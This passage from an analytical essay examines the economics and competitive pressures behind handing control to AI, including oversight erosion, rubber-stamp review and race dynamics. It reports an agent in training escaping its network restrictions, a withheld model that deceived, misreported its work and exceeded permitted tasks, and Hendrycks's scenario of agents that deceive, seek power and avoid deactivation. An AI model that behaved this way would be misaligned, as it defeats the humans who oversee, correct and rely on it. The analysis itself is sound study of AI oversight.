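An average gain is also meaningful only if the owner stays in business long enough to earn it. A firm can absorb many losses of $75,000, but probably not one of $7.5 billion, and a bankrupt firm can't make the loss back. Cautious owners should therefore give a catastrophe more weight than the formula does. Less cautious owners may give it less, because other people bear the losses they can't pay, which is a problem for liability and insurance.

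### Keeping a person in charge so that they pay attention

The formula treats the reviewer's skill as fixed, but people work harder at decisions they get to make. In *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) study when this justifies leaving the final decision to a person. They adapt Aghion and Tirole's model of formal and real authority.

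In their model, an owner must choose among several projects. One is best for the owner, another is best for an employee, and some are so harmful that doing nothing is better than choosing blindly. The employee can work to find out which is which and succeeds with probability *e*. The AI finds out with probability *E* and needs no motivation. The owner decides who has the final say before the employee decides how hard to work.

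If the employee has the final say, she picks her own favourite when she has identified it, and otherwise follows the AI. If the AI has it, it picks the owner's favourite when it can, and otherwise the owner takes the employee's advice. Let *α* be the value to the owner of the employee's favourite, as a fraction of the value of the best project. On the same scale, the owner can expect

*eα* + (1 − *e*)*E* when the employee decides, and

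*E* + (1 − *E*)*eα* when the AI decides.

For a given amount of effort from the employee, the owner never does worse with the AI in charge. But the employee then has less reason to make an effort, because her work matters only when the AI fails to find an answer. If she had the final say, her work would also let her choose her own favourite over the AI's recommendation.

An invented example shows how this can reverse the result. Suppose a grid company's AI finds the company's best option 80% of the time, while an operator working without AI would find her own preferred option 70% of the time. Her preferred option is worth 90% as much to the company as its best one, and the company's best option is worth half as much to her as her own. The burden of her effort rises with the square of that effort. Once the AI arrives, she finds her preferred option only 42% of the time if she keeps the final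 say, and 14% if she loses it. The company gets 84% of the best possible value with her in charge and 83% with the AI in charge, so it should leave the decision to her, even though the AI is better informed than she ever was.

Athey told Miller (2020), in an article for Stanford's business school, that an owner may want people in charge "because that motivates them to pay attention". Her model also allows for owners who deliberately use a worse AI. They might choose what Athey and colleagues call "unreliable AI", which fails often enough to keep staff alert, or "antagonistic AI", whose recommendations staff dislike so much that they do their own research. For example, a hiring manager who prefers candidates like himself might read every application to argue against an unbiased system's choices.

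This gives a selfish owner only a weak reason to withhold control. In the invented example, withholding it gains about two percentage points, and that advantage disappears once the AI finds the best option more than 87.5% of the time. A perfect AI always gets the final say. The operator's effort falls sharply even when she keeps her authority, so an owner who adds a good AI but leaves a person to sign off shouldn't expect that person to be as careful as before.

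The model is purely theoretical. It also favours the AI through the assumption that an AI that knows the answer chooses what the owner wants, apart from a bias the owner knows about. The model therefore can't show how much weight an owner should give Grace's worry that nobody can be sure of an AI system's goals.

### When checking costs more than it is worth

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect the cost of checking to become the main limit on what people can safely get from AI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. They compare what it costs to have AI do a task with what it costs a person to verify the result. The cost of automation falls as computing power grows. In the simple version of their model, the cost of verification is

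*wt* / *S*,

where *w* is the expert's wage, *t* is how long it takes for the result to show whether the work was good, and *S* is the expert's experience. A programmer learns within milliseconds that code won't compile, but an investor in a new company may wait years to find out whether the choice was sound. Experience helps, since an expert can often foresee a bad outcome without waiting for it. But experts also charge more, and if their wages rise faster than their speed, checking gets more expensive.

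An owner should pay no more to check a task than the loss the check prevents, which is $6 per decision in the trading example. Catalini and colleagues call the tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to check the "Runaway Risk Zone". As computing power grows, almost every task becomes cheap to automate, but checking still depends on human experience and on how quickly results appear. Unless checking also gets cheaper, the zone grows, and owners find it profitable to use AI without checking its work.

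Reviewers may also become scarcer. Experts learn by doing routine work, which AI takes over first, so a company that automates its junior jobs trains fewer people who could check the system later. Catalini and colleagues suggest more practice in simulations, and better records that reveal errors sooner. They warn against relying on AI to check AI, because similar systems may miss the same errors. An owner who relied on such checks would spend less on checking and see more work verified, while the real risk increased.

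This explains why a sensible owner might stop checking, but not how often that will happen, because Catalini and colleagues haven't estimated the size of the zone from data. They also assume that unverified AI work uses up resources and adds nothing to the economy's useful output. This seems too pessimistic, since the trading firm's unchecked decisions were mostly good. By their account, a 2025 paper by Agrawal and co-authors concludes instead that better AI tools make flexible human judgment more valuable, so full automation becomes less likely. Catalini and colleagues reply that machines will gradually learn that judgment too, partly from the records that human experts create as they check.

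### How software companies handle the volume

Software development offers the best evidence of what owners do when AI produces more work than people can review. Programmers usually submit a change as a pull request, which colleagues can examine before it becomes part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of completed pull requests per engineer within a year.

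The company reached the target after ten months. To separate the effect of AI from other changes, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after adopting the tools with the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. They cautiously estimated that AI raised a developer's output by about half at the level of use in April 2026. Total pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, partly because more people were submitting them. The number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each reviewer's load doubled.

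| Measure | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. A reviewer may read a change carefully and have no comments, but it seems unlikely that reviewers with twice the work were reading as carefully. Late in the period, the company began to let automated checks approve some changes by themselves, because it had run out of review capacity and chose not to slow down to the speed of its reviewers.

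So far, the company has little visible reason to regret this. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but caution that their measures miss many defects, outages and long-term maintenance problems. The company could also learn very little from these measures about an error that happens once in a thousand years. An owner that watched only these figures would conclude that human review had been costing more than it saved.

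These figures come from one company that was keen on AI and set no limit on what staff could spend on the tools. The review figures also describe a trend, whereas the estimate of AI's effect on output comes from comparing developers. The evidence from public software projects is more mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations that work on AI. Humans reviewed about 80% of pull requests without traces of AI, and this share hardly changed over time. The rate for pull requests with such traces was typically 8 percentage points lower, but weighting the results by contributor removed the gap. Among people who ran fleets of agents, the rate fell below 30%. Their rate was already lower in early 2024, at about 50%, so agents can't explain the whole difference.

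*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests by a person working with AI were closed without explicit review. Among these AI-assisted pull requests, changes from people with little responsibility for the code were approved faster and with less scrutiny than changes from core members, whereas core members had the advantage on both when AI wasn't used.

AI can help review code as well as write it. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found that 79% of developers used AI to understand a change or guide their review. But it found no evidence that this removes the problem of volume, and its interviews suggest that developers turn to AI because they already have too much to review.

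Code is also unusually easy to check because programmers can run tests, so *t* is short in Catalini and colleagues' terms. If companies can't keep up with reviewing software, owners in fields where errors take years to appear will probably find review even harder.

### Whether a person improves on the AI

Even an owner with enough reviewers might ask whether they improve the decisions. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured how people performed alone, how AI performed alone and how the two performed together. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95% of the human-AI arrangements, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

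On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination did 0.46 better than people alone when people outperformed the AI, but 0.54 worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people.

In one set of experiments in the analysis, combining AI with people gave less accurate results than AI alone on one task and more accurate results on another. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55% and the combination 69%. In identifying birds, the AI was also right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time and the combination 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the AI. If so, human approval will become less useful as AI becomes better at the task than the people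 giving approval.

Newer experiments mostly fit this pattern. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) tested how well people detect lies when advised by a model that was right 90% of the time. The people were right only 76% of the time, and would have done better by always following the model. In *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a randomised study of medical advice, doctors who could consult OpenAI's GPT-5.4 improved modestly but still scored below leading AI models working alone. They often left out good recommendations that the AI had given them. If they had added all of these to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than either the doctors' actual plans or the AI's, so the doctors knew things the AI had missed.

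There are exceptions, though, in which people who were weaker than the AI still improved on its results. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) concerns court rulings against people who haven't responded to a claim. Unassisted reviewers did worse than the AI on every legal requirement they checked, but reviewers with AI generally did better than either. They accepted some of the AI's mistakes but caught most of them. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), people answering questions alone got just over a third right. With AI, they got 81.7% right, more than the roughly 75% they would have got by always using the best AI on their team for each question.

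The design of these experiments may explain part of the poor average. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, went back to the 74 papers behind the pooled analysis. The typical study gave people 30 tasks in a single session, with no practice, and never told them whether they had been right, so they had little chance to learn when to trust the AI. Only ten papers included conditions with such feedback. In these, people and AI together did slightly better than the better of the two alone, though the difference could be chance. The gap between conditions with and without feedback was larger when people also saw explanations from the AI. Together they scored 0.30 standard deviations above the better of the two with feedback, and 0.31 below it without. No study varied the feedback experimentally, so Berger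 and colleagues treat this as a promising lead and call for experiments to test it directly.

Control room operators get plenty of feedback about everyday decisions. For example, they see within minutes whether a line has cooled down. But they get almost no feedback about the rare errors that would matter most, so they could become very good at supervising the system on ordinary days without learning when to overrule it in a crisis.

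What the reviewer knows also matters. In the mathematical model in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026), a person who combined all the evidence correctly would never make the team less accurate than the AI. Real people may count the same evidence twice, once in their own judgment and again in the AI's advice. When they do, even a more capable AI can make the team less accurate. An operator who looks at the same screens as the system therefore adds little and may do harm, while one who is on the phone to a repair crew may know something the system doesn't.

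These experiments mostly measure average accuracy, but an owner of a critical resource may have good reason to accept a lower average. Suppose the trading firm's reviewers also wrongly blocked one good decision in twenty. That would cost 50 cents per decision, far less than the $6 they save by catching serious errors. The reviewers might score lower than the AI on an ordinary test and still be worth their wages. But that depends on their catching serious errors at about the assumed rate, and none of these experiments tested people against a system trying to get a harmful decision past them.

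An owner could spend less on reviewers by letting the AI choose which cases they see. *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration* describes an experiment in which people and an AI shared a classification task. Together they could outperform the AI alone, but only when the AI decided which cases to pass to people. Its delegation improved the results even when the people were bad at the task. When people chose what to delegate, they chose poorly, although they tried to follow the strategy they had been given. Letting an honest system choose is an efficient use of scarce reviewers, and an owner interested in profit would probably do it. But a misaligned system would then be choosing which of its own decisions people checked.

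## Competition between owners, and agreements to hold back

The single owner's formula left out rivals, so it gave the trading firm $10 per decision whatever other firms did. In a real market, a faster rival reaches the best trades first, so a firm that reviews every trade earns less once its rival stops reviewing. An owner who would prefer to keep people in charge may therefore hand over control because a rival already has.

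### A game between two firms

Suppose two trading firms have equally good AI systems. Each must decide whether to review its system's trades or delegate, meaning let the system trade without approval. The table gives illustrative figures for one firm's yearly profit in millions of dollars, after the expected cost of errors. The other firm faces the same figures.

| | Rival reviews | Rival delegates |
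|---|---|---|
| Firm reviews | 6 | 2 |
| Firm delegates | 9 | 4 |

In a simple example, two rival firms each choose whether to review their AI system's decisions or delegate them without review. If its rival reviews, a firm earns 9 by delegating and 6 by reviewing. If its rival delegates, the firm earns 4 by delegating and 2 by reviewing. Each firm earns more by delegating whatever its rival does, so both delegate and earn 4, though both would earn 6 if they both reviewed. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it can arise even if neither firm is careless or misjudges its system. The firms could promise each other to review, but each would gain 3 by breaking the promise if the other kept it.

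The dilemma exists only because each firm earns less when both delegate (4) than when both hold back (6). That is plausible where speed helps a firm only if it is faster than its rival. When both firms delegate, neither gets to the trades first, but both still suffer the extra errors. If delegating made trading more profitable for everyone, the firms might earn 7 each by delegating and would have no reason to agree to hold back. People outside the firms would bear part of the damage from errors, so they might still want the firms to hold back.

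A penalty for delegating can change the choice. If the penalty is *d*, a firm that delegates earns 9 − *d* when its rival reviews and 4 − *d* when its rival delegates. Reviewing is better against a rival that reviews if *d* is above 3, and against a rival that delegates if *d* is above 2, so a penalty above 3 makes reviewing the better choice whatever the rival does.

With a penalty of 2.5, a firm still does better by delegating if its rival reviews (6.5 against 6), but it does better by reviewing if its rival delegates (2 against 1.5). One firm will probably delegate while the other reviews. The firm that delegates would then earn most of the profit and have no human checks.

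The penalty also has to be likely. If only one breach in three is discovered, the penalty for each of those must be above 9. That is more than the firm earned by delegating, so a firm with no other money couldn't pay it.

### Whether outsiders would impose the penalty

Customers, voters or a government could penalize owners who delegate control to AI. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues doubt that these groups would, because competition pushes them to rely on AI too.

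Their argument starts with the reasons why economies, governments and cultures serve people as well as they do. People vote and choose what to buy, but Kulveit and colleagues think it may matter even more that all three depend on human work. Wages have taken about 60% of American output for over a century. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and a belief that ruins the people who hold it tends to die out with them. The argument then has four steps:

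1. Firms delegate decisions to AI to keep up with rivals. Copying an AI system is cheap, while a human expert needs years of training. Employers also pay taxes and follow rules for human workers that don't apply to AI. Because firms and workers expect automation, they invest less in human skills, which makes automation harder to avoid.
2. States delegate to keep up with other states. Rulers may also prefer AI officials, who don't take bribes or build up power of their own as long as the rulers control them. A state that lives on taxes from AI profits needs its citizens less, much as some oil-rich states do now.
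3. People turn to AI for company, advice and entertainment. Once much of social life passes through AI systems, anyone who refuses to use them misses out.
4. Each change makes the others harder to resist. Companies that profit from AI can spend the money on lobbying and advertising. A government could support people who have lost their wages, but those people would then depend on a government that no longer needed their taxes.

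The fourth step matters most for the two trading firms, because it explains why outsiders might not penalise them. Kulveit and colleagues cite the tobacco industry, which used its money for decades to influence policy and public attitudes. But the companies eventually lost much of that fight, and many governments now tax and restrict smoking. Kulveit and colleagues also describe the links between economy, culture and state as indifferent to human values. If so, the links can spread restraint as well as delegation. The argument is a good reason not to count on outsiders, but it doesn't show that they will fail.

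It is also mostly a forecast, which past figures can't settle. Workers kept their share of output through a century of automation, which might suggest that they will keep it again. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines took over narrow tasks, whereas AI could take over nearly all mental work.

Competition might change the AI systems as well as their owners. Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that natural selection will act on AI systems, because they differ and firms copy the ones that do well. Traits that help a system spread will therefore become common, even if nobody wants them. He imagines one firm that tells its agent not to break the law and another that tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent has more options, so it will sometimes do better, and other firms will copy it or lose business. He expects the most successful agents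 to deceive people, seek power and avoid deactivation. A careful developer can't prevent this alone, because less careful developers will supply the more successful agents.

Hendrycks presents this story as speculative. Suppose that firms whose agents have weak limits start with 1% of the market and grow by 20% relative to the rest with each new generation of models. They will have about half the market after 25 generations. If lawsuits and lost customers make them shrink by 5% per generation instead, their share will keep falling. As in the two-firm game, the result depends on whether breaking limits is still profitable after the penalty. But here nobody needs to make that choice knowingly, since a firm may copy a rival's successful agent without finding out why it succeeds.

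### Rival states and AI-run attacks

No court or regulator has the power to fine both of two rival states. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect states and companies to lose control gradually as a result, without an AI system seizing anything. Managers who won't rely on AI lose to those who will. AI then speeds up business so much that people need more AI to follow it. A modern army without AI would lose to one that had it, so governments come to depend on automated defence.

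They also argue that rivalry changes how much danger leaders will accept. Before the first atomic test, some physicists feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable chance at three in a million. In a race to have AI systems build better AI systems, Hendrycks and colleagues think officials might tolerate a more than 10% chance of losing control if they expected to fall behind otherwise. The 2 in the table is a bad year for a trading firm, but it might mean losing a war for a government.

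Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, sets out four ways in which such a race could end:

- The racers stop, by agreement or because somebody forces them to.
- One side wins and stops the others.
- They destroy one another's ability to race.
- They all keep going and reach superintelligence at about the same time.

Aguirre thinks the last three lead to war or to AI being in charge, and that the first is hard to reach because each side expects that if it stops, the other will rush ahead. Commanders who face an enemy with faster AI will have to accept their own system's plans without understanding them. He asks when the commanders' role will shrink to clicking "yes, go ahead".

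But Aguirre also argues that states might stop, because a government that loses control of its AI systems could lose control of its country, whichever side built them. If leaders believed this, the payoff of 4 for delegating against a rival that delegates would fall far below the payoff of 2 for holding back, and there would be no dilemma. He sees a precedent near the end of the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union came to accept that even an unanswered nuclear attack would be a disaster for the attacker. Large arms reductions followed. Whether states race to delegate may therefore depend more on their leaders' beliefs about the danger than on the danger itself.

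According to one argument, even a state or company that wants no part in a race will have to rely on AI to defend itself. Attackers with AI can search for weaknesses without rest, adapt when a defence blocks them, and strike many targets at once. People can't respond that fast, so a defender has to let an AI system act without human approval. Hendrycks and colleagues describe an attack that switches household thermostats on and off every few minutes. The power surges could burn out transformers, which can take years to replace. Aguirre considers a world in which people have released powerful AI agents that copy themselves and can't be recalled. He thinks good AI systems might contain them, but only if people gave those systems huge authority.

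A recent incident at OpenAI gives some idea of how slowly people respond. On 20 September 2026, an agent in training that should have had no internet access found a gap in its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that a monitoring system alerted the company after 15 minutes. OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later, and an attacker could do a lot of damage to a power grid in that time.

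Still, faster decisions wouldn't solve every problem a defender has. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that infrastructure often runs on outdated software for years, because it can't stop for repairs or because the software's maker has gone out of business. An AI system might find a flaw in a second and still be unable to fix it. A grid company could also let an AI system disconnect suspicious computers by itself while an operator kept control of the power stations, though a wrong disconnection might leave operators unable to see part of the network. The need for speed is therefore a strong reason for owners to let AI run some of their defences, but a much weaker reason to let it run the infrastructure itself.

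### Evidence that caution can pay

Competition doesn't always reward firms that delegate carelessly. In self-driving cars, the careful Waymo leads, while Cruise lost its licence. Losing a licence is a penalty far above 3, and crashes on public streets are hard to hide. But a trading firm that stops reviewing its trades doesn't risk such a visible accident, and in most cases it doesn't risk an immediate ban.

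Nuclear technology has a longer record. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States did, and the two countries built tens of thousands of warheads. No comparable race took place over nuclear power, although cheap electricity is also valuable to a country. Several countries slowed or abandoned their nuclear power programmes after the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986.

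The likely reason is that a reactor is worth about as much to its owner however many its neighbours have, whereas a government judges how many warheads it needs by counting its rival's. Trading systems and military AI resemble warheads in this respect. A regional power grid is more like a reactor, because its owner usually has no competitor for the same customers and loses little if the company in the next region lets AI run the control room. The owner could still face indirect pressure, for example if factories moved to the region with cheaper electricity, but the two-firm game describes its situation poorly.

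### Anthropic's refusal

In 2026, the United States military tested an AI developer's willingness to hold back. Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the Defense Department (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) and was the first leading AI developer to put its models on the government's classified networks. Its contracts had never covered using Claude for mass surveillance of people in the United States or for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no person involved. The department demanded the right to "any lawful use" of Claude.

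Anthropic's chief executive refused on 26 February, in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He objected that today's AI systems are too unreliable to run autonomous weapons and that the necessary oversight doesn't exist, though he wrote that such weapons may prove critical to national defence. He said that Anthropic had offered to work with the department on reliability, but that the department hadn't accepted.

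Amodei also said the department had threatened to remove Anthropic from its systems, declare the company a "supply chain risk", or force it to drop the limits under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct industry for national defence. He called the last two threats contradictory because the department would be treating Claude as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

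The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, quoted by DW, denied any interest in the uses that Anthropic had ruled out, which were mass surveillance of Americans and autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. The department objected to a supplier setting conditions. In a post quoted by Free Press Journal, it refused to let "ANY company dictate the terms regarding how we make operational decisions". Fortune (2026) suggested that the two sides might define "autonomous" and "surveillance" differently. Anthropic complained that the department's proposed compromise included wording that would let the department ignore the safeguards whenever it liked.

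President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on 27 February that they would remove Anthropic from the government's supply chain. OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon hours later, according to Boise State Public Radio's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). In March, the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove all Anthropic products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work.

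Anthropic challenged two designations in court, with opposite results. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin struck down the first. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that she thought the department could choose another supplier, but found that it had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the second by two votes to one. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains that this designation rests on a broader law, which covers anyone who might "manipulate" a product's design or operation. The majority held that Anthropic does this when it trains Claude to refuse certain tasks. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) notes that the judges didn't doubt the company's good intentions but considered them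 irrelevant. By mid-November, Anthropic had challenged the appeals court's ruling, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

In the two-firm game, the firm that delegates is penalized. In this case the developer that held back was penalized instead, and the customer quickly found another supplier. The timing of OpenAI's deal shows that a single refusal does little to limit a buyer who has alternatives, though it doesn't prove that OpenAI accepted the uses Anthropic had refused.

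The appeals ruling may matter more in the long run. Training a limit into the model is one of the strongest ways to enforce it, because it doesn't depend on the customer keeping a promise. If the ruling stands, a developer that does this can lose its defence contracts and its sales to other defence contractors. Some developers can afford to lose that income. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had already given up several hundred million dollars by cutting off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party. A smaller developer, or one that depended on the military for most of its income, would find it harder to keep such a limit.

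### OpenAI's withheld model

In September, OpenAI voluntarily cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October in ChatGPT and in Codex, its programming tool. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that OpenAI did so because, in its own tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done. The model also went beyond the tasks it had permission for, without checking first. Saachi Jain, who heads safety systems at OpenAI, said it "didn't quite meet the bar".

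The same model had become less prone to what OpenAI calls "model laziness", or stopping before a task is complete. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports Jain's view that it is hard to make an agent both push through obstacles and stay within its permitted scope. This supports part of Hendrycks's argument, because the version that was better at finishing tasks was also worse at respecting limits. But OpenAI noticed the problem and did not release that version, so in this case selection worked against the trait he fears.

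OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, only about seven weeks after cancelling the earlier model. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI claimed that the new model beat Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a test of professional work, at a fraction of the cost. The release came days before Anthropic was due to list its shares. OpenAI also said that the new model's documents followed users' directions more closely, but a system can write a spreadsheet exactly as asked and still use an account without permission.

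OpenAI had less to lose by waiting because GPT-6 Astra was already on sale. A developer whose rivals were a year ahead might judge the same test results differently. In September, the heads of both OpenAI and Anthropic joined calls for the industry to slow down, but in November Bloomberg still described the two companies as competing fiercely for business customers.

### Promises about nuclear weapons

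Governments' clearest promises to leave a decision to people concern nuclear weapons. In a joint paper to the 2022 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, Britain, France and the United States promised to keep human control and involvement in every action critical to informing and carrying out a decision to use nuclear weapons. In Lima in November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the White House. Russia did not join either statement.

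The promise in the 2022 paper also covers the information that leaders receive, while the 2024 statement mentions only the decision. Suppose an AI system warns a president of incoming missiles and recommends a response, and the president has ten minutes to decide. The president keeps the formal authority, but the system that raised the alarm has much of the real authority. Hendrycks and colleagues consider the careful use of AI in military command increasingly essential. A government could do much of what they advise without breaking the 2024 promise.

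Nobody can inspect a rival's launch procedures closely enough to confirm that it is keeping its promise to leave launch decisions to humans. The promise is fairly easy to keep, though, because a government gains little by breaking it. A country with missiles on hidden submarines can retaliate after an attack, so it doesn't need a machine that launches within seconds. Leaders also have an obvious reason to keep this power for themselves.

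Hendrycks and colleagues list a "transparent ocean", in which AI helps to locate submarines, as a possible military breakthrough. A government that feared losing its submarines in a first strike would have much more reason to automate its response.

### When restraint holds

The two trading firms can each earn more than 4 a year if they expect to compete for many years. Suppose each agrees to review for as long as the other does, and to delegate permanently if it discovers a breach. If both keep the agreement, each earns 6 a year. A firm that cheats earns 9 a year until its rival finds out, and 4 a year after that.

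Let *δ* be the weight a firm gives to next year's profit relative to this year's, and *k* the number of years before its rival discovers the breach. Over time, keeping the agreement is worth 6 / (1 − *δ*), and breaking it is worth (9 − 5*δ*ᵏ) / (1 − *δ*). Keeping it therefore pays at least as well whenever

*δ*ᵏ ≥ 0.6.

If *δ* is 0.9, the agreement holds when a breach is discovered within four years but fails when it stays hidden for five. If the reward for cheating were smaller, at 7 a year instead of 9, the agreement could hold even when a breach stayed hidden for ten years.

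This is a serious problem for agreements about human approval, because breaches are unusually hard to detect. Inspectors can find a large data centre, but they would find it much harder to tell whether an officer had studied an order before signing it or had signed because the system recommended it. In Anthropic's court case, government lawyers argued that AI models are so large and opaque that the Pentagon can't evaluate them as it would a piece of hardware. If a buyer can't tell what is in a model it uses every day, a rival state is very unlikely to be able to check it from outside. Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary halt to AI development partly for this reason. They add that militaries want the abilities that would trigger the halt.

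An agreement is also easier to keep among a few parties. If one of two firms cheats, the other knows who did it, and its response hurts the firm that cheated. Among a hundred firms, one firm's breach does very little harm to each of the others, and if they all respond by delegating to AI systems, they mostly punish one another. There are few enough leading developers for an agreement to be possible, while thousands of owners use their systems. But an agreement between developers would have to include every supplier a customer could turn to, as the Pentagon dispute showed.

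A shared view of the danger can remove the temptation to cheat. But partial agreement didn't resolve the dispute between Anthropic and the department. The department denied any interest in weapons that operate without human involvement, and Anthropic considered today's AI too unreliable to run them, yet they couldn't agree on who should set the limits.

The firms' agreement also depends on each firm expecting to face the others again. If a state expects that breaking an agreement will give it a permanent advantage, the threat of later punishment won't deter it. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that rivals sabotage any project that looks like a bid for dominance before it succeeds, with cyberattacks or even physical attacks on data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. Rivals would have to recognise such a project in time, and a mistake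 could start a war. The approach also suits only a sudden bid for power, because no rival would risk a war to stop an army from giving its AI systems slightly more authority each year.

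## How control passes in small steps and becomes hard to take back

In 2016, an AI system advised Google's staff on how to cool the company's data centres. Two years later, its successor directly controlled the cooling in several of them. Large data centres are a critical resource, and the engineers published their reasons for the change, so this is an unusually clear example of a careful owner giving control to an AI system.

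### From advice to control at Google

Servers in a data centre give off heat, which pumps, chillers and cooling towers have to remove. The best settings depend on the weather, the workload and how the machines affect one another, and engineers can't write a rule for every combination. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes training neural networks on past readings from thousands of sensors. One set of networks predicted how efficiently the building would use energy. Two more sets predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, to keep the recommended settings within operating limits.

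The researchers tested the recommendations by switching them on and off in a working data centre. The 40% saving that MIRI's essay cites applied only to the energy used for cooling. The site's total energy overhead, which also includes electrical losses, fell by 15%.

At this stage operators still vetted each recommendation and carried it out. According to *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018), this ended because the operators themselves asked whether they could get similar savings without doing the work by hand. They said they had learned from the system, for instance to spread the cooling load over more equipment, but that following its advice took too much effort and supervision.

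Their complaint is easy to understand. The newer system reads the sensors and chooses new settings every five minutes, or 288 times a day. If an operator needed two minutes to check and enter each set, the job would take nearly ten hours a day.

Google kept many other limits. The system discards actions it isn't confident about and checks the rest against constraints that the operators wrote. The data centre's own controller then checks them again. If the system breaks a safety constraint, control passes automatically to a neutral state. Operators can override any action or leave AI control at any time, and the older rule-based software then takes over.

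Direct control cut the cooling system's energy use by 12% at launch and by around 30% nine months later, compared with its use before AI control. DeepMind had kept the system to a narrow range of settings, giving up some savings for safety, and planned to widen that range as the technology matured. That was sensible engineering, but it meant that a good record would be used to loosen the limits that had replaced human approval. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data center cooling and industrial control* (Gasparik, Gamble and Gao, 2018), Google's version of the announcement, quotes an operator, Dan Fuenffinger, who said that "rules don't get better over time, but AI does" and was amazed that the system had learned to use winter weather to make colder water.

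Luo, Paduraru and colleagues then took the method outside Google. In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022), they report savings of about 9% and 13% at two sites, a university campus and a building with shops, flats and a clinic. They say their safety limits could guarantee that the system's settings stayed within a permitted range, but could not guarantee the results of those settings, such as a later water temperature, because that depended on the system predicting them correctly. The sites could tolerate small violations, and the engineers made manual adjustments when necessary.

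All these figures come from the companies involved, and cooling is a task that tolerates mistakes fairly well. Still, each step came after the system had performed well, brought a measurable saving and left people some way to take back control.

### How approval becomes a formality

Google's operators dropped the approval step openly. Elsewhere the step often survives on paper after people have stopped doing it properly.

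In a hypothetical case, a reviewer receives 100 requests a day from an AI agent, and one request in a thousand is dangerous. Each request takes 30 seconds to read, so a careful reviewer spends 50 minutes a day and meets a dangerous request about once every ten days. A colleague who approves everything unread saves the 50 minutes and makes the same decisions on most days. After some months, their manager sees that people approve nearly everything and that the requests hold up work, and relaxes the rule requiring approval.

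Reviewers have good reason to pay somewhat less attention as harmless requests accumulate. A reviewer might begin by expecting one request in ten to be dangerous, and give that guess as much weight as ten observed requests. After 90 harmless requests, the reviewer should expect only one in a hundred to be dangerous. But a run of harmless requests, like a clean test record, is weak evidence of what a system will request in an emergency or whether it is misaligned.

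Justified trust is hard to distinguish from carelessness in real data. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that as reviewers approved more code written by AI agents, they wrote 28% fewer comments. The paper considers three explanations: reviewers had learned that the code was good, they were overloaded, or they had begun approving by reflex. It favours the last, arguing that well-founded trust would raise approvals without making inspection shallower. It also accepts that some of the reduced effort may be rational, which seems right, since people normally check trusted colleagues less closely.

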